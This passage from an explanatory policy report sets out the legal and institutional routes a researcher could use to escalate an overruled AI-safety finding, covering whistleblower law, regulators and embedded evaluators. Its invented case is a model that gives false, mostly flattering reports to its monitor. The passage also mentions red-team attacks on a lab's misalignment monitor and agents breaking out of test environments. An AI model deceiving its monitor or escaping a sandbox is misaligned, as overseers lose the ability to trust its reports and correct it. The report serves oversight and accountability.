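U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a pending Senate bill, would fill much of this gap by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation". The term covers any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, as well as "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five senators from both parties.

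That second part fits an overruled researcher unusually well, because their complaint is that leadership failed to respond. The company would say that it responded appropriately by considering the finding and rejecting it. Even if the company were right, the researcher could keep the protection as long as their belief was reasonable.

The danger must still be "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues argue that this is a much lower bar than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and that courts applying the same wording in the law for government employees have not required a catastrophe. In those cases, the federal appeals court looks at how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The table of 1,000 tasks shows none of these, so the researcher would have to explain what damage the model could do while misleading its monitor.

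Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to address the problem. The bill doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

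The bill's six-year time limit, which Legal 500 highlights, applies to the court action. For the first complaint, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation safety statute with a 90-day deadline, so an employee who waited a year could lose the claim before the six-year limit became relevant.

Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. That bill was still pending in early November. If neither version becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

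The Act would make it safer to report the finding to the federal government, but it would not require any agency to investigate it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The bill probably would have, but someone in government would still have needed to understand the warning and have the power to act on it.

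### New York and Illinois

A researcher who works in New York already has broader protection than one in California. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may report a suspected violation of law, or an activity they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", to a supervisor or a public body. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to even one person can meet the public-danger test. Public bodies include state and federal agencies and members of Congress.

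The statute normally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they report outside the company. An overruled researcher has already done that and should keep proof of it.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents. It lacks SB 53's chapter on employees, so staff will rely on section 740. A breach of the RAISE Act will violate state law, which gives staff a second ground for a protected report.

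The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred. If the state applies the deadline that way, executives who call the misreports mistakes could argue, as under SB 53, that the 72 hours never began. The department mainly supervises banks and insurers, and the new office has yet to show that it can assess interpretability evidence.

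Illinois's SB 315 is best known for requiring annual audits of frontier developers. Mondaq's description of the audits mentions no protection for employees. Whether or not SB 315 protects them, staff who work in Illinois can use the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, Illinois has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as a state that protects more than reports of lawbreaking.

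Which of these laws applies generally depends on where the employee works. A researcher in San Francisco cannot rely on New York's more generous statute, even if the employer has an office in Manhattan.

### Federal bills that would displace state law

The state routes may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objecting that such an order "can't block states". Congress can, by passing a federal law that overrides state law on the same subject (preemption).

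Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. The draft also includes whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later divided it into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

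In exchange, it would have an under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A researcher could then write to a federal official, though a disputed explanation of 40 misreports would rarely show that a catastrophe was imminent.

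Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill of its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. Commerce Department officials would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

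Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, objects that the government would also have to prove that no milder measure would work, and that each order would lapse after 45 days. He thinks the draft was meant to stop states from halting dangerous models as well, although the leaked text doesn't connect that clause to the section that overrides state law. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that action would not depend on one official in Washington.

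Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the threshold came directly from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse. He added that a court could stop a developer's internal use of a model, which even thezvi considers a big improvement. Anthropic planned to revise the wording on preemption. Cimino said the draft already let states keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability.

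Charlie Bullock of LawAI takes a middle position, calling Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he granted that someone who distrusts the president might sensibly want weaker emergency powers. He also criticised the draft for not requiring the government to license auditors, since unlicensed auditors could compete to offer companies the least bothersome inspection.

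Cimino's assurance about whistleblower laws is accurate but incomplete. The best grounds for a report under SB 53 are a company's breach of its safety framework or a misleading statement, which qualify because they violate state law. If Congress overrode the underlying duties, the whistleblower protection would remain in law, but employees would have fewer state violations to report.

California's general whistleblower law also covers violations of federal law, so employees could probably report breaches of the new federal duties instead. Business Today reports that the draft would also require developers to maintain their own whistleblower protections. The bigger loss would be California's attorney general as a recipient of reports, because that office would have little left to enforce on frontier safety. A researcher who distrusted the Commerce Department would have no equivalent authority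 to report to.

The November elections made the harsher versions less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only less stringent state laws. If that version passes, a researcher could gain a federal reporting route and keep the Californian one.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to public health and safety, for example. A code of practice that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of these risks. This helps an overruled researcher because ignoring a serious danger can itself break the law, whereas in California the researcher often has to find a separate promise that the company has broken.

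The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report a suspected breach in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. They can explain how they measured the feature without giving their name, although in the invented case leadership would probably recognise the table.

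Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the rules on these models. In the invented case, it could begin by requesting the company's documents on the monitor and the 1,000 tasks. If those were insufficient, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. Experts with that access could run the comparison between tasks of equal difficulty.

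If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and these alerts are one of the main triggers for an evaluation. The researcher has no formal right to petition the panel, so the most direct way to reach it is probably to ask the AI Office to share the report.

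The Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model just because one insider asks. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the AI Office may have little power over a model that only the developer's staff use. The researcher has a much stronger reason to write if the company plans to release the model in Europe. The office has technical staff, and in 2025 it sought about €9 million of outside help with AI safety, including on loss of control. Its enforcement powers are only months old, and it may prefer to start with missing paperwork rather than a dispute about whether a model is misaligned.

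The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. The protection extends to reports of reasonable suspicions and to reports made to EU bodies. A researcher in a company's Paris or Dublin office can therefore report through the AI Office's tool and be protected under national law.

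The EU's whistleblower directive probably doesn't protect a researcher employed in California, because it works through the laws of the member states, which don't ordinarily govern a dismissal in San Francisco. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its protected recipients, and California's general law protects reports of violations of American law. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may take their concerns to Europe if no expert alternative exists at home. They may be right about the expertise, but those insiders would be relying on anonymity for protection. The code of practice treats not retaliating against workers who inform authorities as a sign of a healthy safety culture. An employee could quote that to a manager but probably couldn't enforce it in a Californian court.

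### The United Kingdom

British law matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including many contractors, who make a disclosure that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A danger to the health or safety of "any individual" qualifies, so the worker doesn't need to show a risk of mass death. A breach of a legal obligation also qualifies.

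Disclosures are easiest to protect when made to the employer or to a "prescribed person", a body such as the Health and Safety Executive that is on an official list. Members of Parliament are also on the list for many subjects. As of 2025, ministers had not added the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to it.

The rules for wider disclosures may still protect a report to the institute. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances. An overruled researcher has already given the employer substantially the same information, which helps. But a tribunal would decide whether the disclosure was reasonable only afterwards, so the researcher can't be sure of protection before reporting.

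The institute employs specialists who test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, so they could ask informed questions about the feature. The institute depends on companies for access and can't require a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. It could raise the matter with the developer, as long as this didn't reveal the researcher's identity.

| Authority | Who has protection for reporting | What it can hear | Ability to weigh the finding | What it can order |
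|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Anyone reporting a securities violation to it; staff of listed companies also when they report internally | Misleading statements to investors | Strong on disclosure, weak on model internals | Document production; it can seek penalties and court orders, but cannot stop a release for safety reasons |
| CAISI | Possibly covered employees under SB 53 | No formal limit, but no published channel | Tests frontier models | Nothing |
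| Members of Congress | Staff of listed companies for fraud reports; New York workers more broadly | Anything | Little technical staff | Committees can compel evidence and testimony |
| New York agencies | Employees and individual contractors in New York | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Still unproven | Attorney general can seek penalties under the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
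| Illinois agencies | Employees in Illinois | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Still unproven | Depends on the law broken |
| European AI Office | Workers under EU member states' laws; probably not staff in California | Suspected breaches of the AI Act, including poor control of systemic risk | Technical staff, a scientific panel and outside experts | The Commission can demand model access, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine |
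| UK AI Security Institute | British workers, if the disclosure was reasonable | No formal limit | Specialists in testing frontier models | Nothing |

The European AI Office comes closest to being able to settle the scientific question, because the Commission can appoint people to run the missing experiment and can act on the result. No American authority can do both. However, the researcher can't force the Commission to begin, and one who works in California would risk their job by asking.

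## Bringing the finding to an independent evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in outside experts without waiting for a regulator to appoint them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. This evaluator can understand the researcher's table, read the logs behind it and perhaps rerun the experiment, so this route comes closest to a scientific review of the finding.

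It is also very new. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

### METR's team at Anthropic

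Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

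That encouragement helps an overruled researcher a great deal, because the company would struggle to call a conversation it had invited a leak. But it is only the employer's permission. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to evaluators, and the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed had worked with outside researchers. A cautious researcher would get the permission in writing.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The limit on customer data shouldn't matter in the invented case, because the logs come from the staff's own use of the model. The limit on architecture is a bigger problem, because a feature sits in a particular part of a model, and the evaluator may need to know which part and how the researcher measured it. The company could probably let METR run the measurement without explaining the whole design. If the company's lawyers have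 investigated the researcher's complaint, METR might see the original experiment but not the reasons the company gave its lawyers for rejecting it, because those could be privileged.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

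### Whether an employee can ask for a review

An employee can offer METR information, but Anthropic has announced no procedure for employees to start a review or request an opinion on an overruled finding, and no requirement that METR reply. METR could read the researcher's table, decide that something else was more urgent, and not mention it again.

It is also unclear whether the researcher and the evaluator could talk in private. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews. If the two share an office, they could presumably talk on a walk, but the company could read any messages they exchange on its systems. Private interviews would also give the evaluator better evidence. If METR asked only the team that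 approved the release about the 40 misreports, it would hear only that team's explanation, that the tasks were difficult.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on. An overruled researcher could ask colleagues to include the objection in any similar critique, and could suggest that METR use its next checklist to ask whether any employee has disputed the company's evidence on alignment.

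### Narrower arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so it would have little reason to examine a misalignment finding. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to assess whether its models behave as intended, but that partnership is at an early stage.

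OpenAI used to keep tighter control of what outsiders published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators, who signed nondisclosure agreements and needed written approval to publish. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, an evaluator who had confirmed the 40 misreports before the release could not have told anyone without OpenAI's consent.

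In October 2026, METR published the results of a pilot exercise at OpenAI. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned models, and they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Both exercises resemble the invented case because they tested whether a monitor can be trusted, but the companies had agreed to the subject beforehand.

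On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit for a disputed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No announced duty to consider it |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | Wrong subject; needs approval to publish |
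| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that only staff use |
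| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

For a researcher at OpenAI, Apollo would be the natural choice of evaluator for the hypothetical finding. Its team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A table of 40 false reports to a monitor would be evidence against that claim, or at least a reason to investigate further.

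However, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumours. The researcher should therefore point Apollo to the logs rather than describe them, so that Apollo can count the misreports itself. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

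thezvi thinks the partners are credible but that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A researcher who says that leadership broke the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore find no evaluator with that job. All three dismissed safety employees criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

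OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Transluce may return in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### What evaluators have published so far

METR's most thorough study of a developer appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

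METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check its reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

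Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this criticism. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to redact details of training methods, but it does much less to justify redacting a count of false reports. He also said the project began before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, whereas the October terms let it redact only narrow categories, so the new terms have not yet been seriously tested.

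Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. An evaluator with full access might likewise study the invented finding for weeks and still not know whether the model was concealing anything.

METR has shown that it will disagree with a developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment in which METR's Ajeya Cotra went further. Based on her reading of her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish replied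 to the study by promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

A company may also revise its own account around the time of a review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Risk Report. The second reflected revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. A revision would be a success for a researcher whose complaint is that a Risk Report left something out.

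The most relevant review shows why access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case on misalignment in October, under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. If that report had omitted 40 misreports in 1,000 tasks, they could not have known unless somebody told them.

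### Testing the invented finding

If the invented developer has an embedded evaluator on METR's terms, and the researcher persuades a member of the evaluator's team to look at the table, the evaluator could confirm the 40 errors from the logs and measure the feature on new tasks.

Next comes the comparison between tasks of equal difficulty that leadership never made. Here are two invented results, both consistent with the original table.

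| Result, among hard tasks only | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty does not explain the pattern | 31 of 48 misreported (65%) | 4 of 102 misreported (4%) |
| Difficulty may explain the pattern | 33 of 50 misreported (66%) | 6 of 10 misreported (60%) |

With the first result, the feature still predicts misreports when all the tasks are hard, so leadership would need a new explanation. With the second, the model misreports hard tasks about equally often whether or not the feature is active. Ten tasks are too few to be confident about the 60%, so the evaluator would want to collect more.

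The evaluator could also check whether the errors are mostly flattering. If honest mistakes were equally likely to be flattering or unflattering, 36 or more out of 40 would be flattering less than once in a million times. Even that pattern could come from a trained reflex, as the loan model's harsh wording may have, rather than an intention to deceive.

Investigating that possibility requires examining the training itself. According to The Decoder, METR said in July that independent researchers investigating a misalignment incident would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that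 tests of a finished model come too late for many risks, since a company's own staff may use the model long before its release, as they already do with the invented model.

The evaluator might agree with only half of the researcher's argument, finding that difficulty doesn't explain the misreports but that nobody has shown concealment either. The evaluator could still say publicly that the monitor receives false reports for reasons the developer doesn't understand. The developer couldn't veto this conclusion, but it could still release the model immediately.

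Publication would still strengthen the researcher's case with the company and the state. Executives who then repeated that the monitor was reliable would find it much harder to argue under SB 53 that their statement was reasonable. The directors could no longer treat the warning as one employee's opinion, and the attorney general would have an expert analysis that his own office might be unable to produce. If the evaluator sided with leadership instead, the researcher would have lost after an independent review of the evidence.

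### Few staff, revocable access and no power to stop a release

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was delighted that Anthropic had granted the access and called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

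Krell is right about a general audit, but checking a disputed finding is a much smaller job. The researcher has already chosen the tasks, counted the errors and identified the missing comparison. Six people can't read everything, so they have more reason to welcome an employee who tells them where to look. METR can also afford to hire, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

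A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR is too close to the company to be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a mostly financial test, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it for money. That test wouldn't catch a friendship between an evaluator and the executive who overruled the finding. METR could address this fairly easily by assigning the case to someone without such ties and disclosing any that remain.

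The company can also withdraw the evaluator's access, as Gyges points out. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could not veto the report, but they could leave without any announcement before approving the use of their private information. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic would find it harder to leave quietly now that its chief executive has made a public promise, but the prospect of embarrassment would restrain it less than a contract with a notice period. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to side with an employee against the leadership.

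The most serious objection is that the evaluator lacks power over the company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can give a bank orders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could fix this by agreeing to delay a release, or at least to respond in writing, whenever its evaluator reports an unresolved dispute about alignment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a rule.

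### Audits in state law and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits will follow a schedule, whether or not an employee has complained, and a company can't cancel one because it disliked the last report. The requirement doesn't appear to oblige auditors to hear an employee who approaches them. But auditors usually interview staff, so a researcher who asks to speak to them might be heard, though not in time to affect a release planned for next week.

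Two Californian proposals concern who audits AI. AB 1405, as debated in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol in a public state registry and let people report auditors' misconduct. A researcher might use it to complain about a corrupt auditor, but it would not entitle an employee to bring a finding to an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Evidence that a model misleads its monitor could matter a great deal to a certifier, but the bill would not entitle an employee to present it.

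The companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Those auditors report to the board committee that the accord calls for, so an overruled researcher should try to get the finding into an auditor's report. But the accord doesn't require auditors to listen to staff.

### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

A researcher whose company has no embedded evaluator, or whose evaluator doesn't reply, can still get an outside opinion. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a free service called Third Opinion for insiders at AI companies who are unsure whether a concern is serious. It helps them phrase a question that contains no confidential information, finds suitable independent experts and passes on their answers. Insiders can remain anonymous.

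In the invented case, the researcher shouldn't send the table. It would be safer to ask, "If an internal feature predicts a model's false reports, and someone suggests the feature only tracks difficulty, what experiment would distinguish the two?" An expert could answer that fully without seeing any data, and could also say whether it's normal to release a model before running the experiment.

The expert couldn't say whether this model is concealing its actions. They would have to trust the researcher's description, and removing identifying details from the question may also remove a detail that would have changed the answer, such as how many features the researcher searched. Leadership could fairly dismiss any stronger conclusion from someone who had never seen the logs.

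The answer would be most useful inside the company, where the researcher could send the directors an independent specialist's advice that the two explanations are testable, along with the test. The answer might also help show later that the researcher's belief was reasonable. But sharing it would reveal that the researcher consulted an outsider, and even a carefully worded question could identify an unreleased model to someone who knows the field. The researcher should therefore have an independent lawyer read the question before sending it.

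## Confidential evidence, dismissal and the remedies for retaliation

A carefully worded question reveals nothing confidential, but it leaves out the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. The logs, the model and the measurements of the feature all belong to the developer. If a researcher shows them to an outsider, the company may sue over the disclosure or dismiss the researcher for it. Different laws govern the two risks, so a researcher who is protected from a lawsuit can still lose the job.

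### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

AI companies normally have staff sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave. Courts generally enforce these agreements, which can cover almost anything an employee learns at work. Trade secrets are a narrower category, limited to information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the invented case, the model's architecture would almost certainly qualify, and the method of measuring the feature might. The bare fact that the model misreported its actions in 40 of 1,000 tasks would be worth little to a competitor, but the agreement probably makes it confidential anyway.

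The law protects some reports even if the agreement forbids them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and the SEC has a similar rule for reports of securities violations. California's general whistleblower law also bars company rules against reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it has an exception for employers' actions against people who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore have the right to report a misleading statement about the monitor but still face a dispute over the technical details attached to the report. SB 53's chapter on employees has no such exception.

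### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, but it also gives whistleblowers an immunity. A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- the recipient is a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer;
- the person makes the disclosure in confidence;
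- its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An employee who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees in a federal trade secrets case against an employee it failed to notify.

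An overruled researcher might not meet the third condition. A researcher who reports that the company misled the public about its monitor is alleging a violation, so they could explain to California's attorney general how they measured the feature. If they report only that the model is dangerous, SB 53 may protect them if they are a covered employee, but the federal immunity may not apply to any trade secrets in the report because they have not alleged a violation. It is therefore safer to name a suspected violation whenever there are reasonable grounds for one.

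The immunity also covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so it wouldn't help a Californian researcher who sent the same details to the European AI Office. It doesn't excuse breaking into systems the researcher had no right to use. It is only a defence to a lawsuit or prosecution, so it doesn't by itself stop the company from dismissing the researcher.

Courts look closely at what employees take. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who took documents from its office and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed whistleblower immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer's suit at the outset because it could not yet tell what he had taken or how he had used it. Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, copied confidential files and reported suspected lawbreaking to regulators, and the bank sued him over the copying.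 In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that whistleblowing justified the copying, a defense that depended partly on whether he had taken more than he reasonably needed. A jury awarded him about $1.5 million in 2022, seven years after he left the bank.

A researcher can usually avoid that fight by not copying anything. The report to the attorney general could identify the system that holds the 1,000 logs, the dates they cover and the name of the analysis file. The state can then demand the logs and the file from the company.

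### Evaluators, journalists and the public

Neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity covers a disclosure to a private evaluator or a journalist. The immunity does extend to disclosures made "indirectly" to officials, which might cover a report that someone else forwards to them, but relying on that word when giving secrets to an evaluator would be reckless.

| Recipient | Immunity for trade secrets | Protection from dismissal in California |
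|---|---|---|
| A manager or executive with authority over the researcher | Not normally needed | Yes, if the report meets SB 53's conditions |
| The researcher's own lawyer | Yes, to report or investigate a suspected violation | SB 53 doesn't list lawyers |
| California's attorney general | Yes, for a suspected violation | Yes, if the report meets SB 53's conditions |
| SEC | Yes, for a suspected violation | Yes, for suspected securities violations |
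| European AI Office | No | Probably not |
| Embedded or other private evaluator | No; the company's permission sets the limits | No |
| Journalist or the public | No | No |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. His view is reasonable for trade secrets, because officials have legal duties of confidentiality that a private group may lack. It is less persuasive when the outside organisation is an evaluator that the company invited in and bound to secrecy.

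Some people will still decide to speak publicly. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing staff who come to think they work for the bad guys. That may well be true, but the person who speaks bears the legal risk. Resigning first removes the risk of dismissal, but the confidentiality agreement still applies.

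### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni tested models for misalignment and had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

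The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at AI companies had been discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, which would make a model's chain of thought less useful for detecting deception. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a company Slack channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

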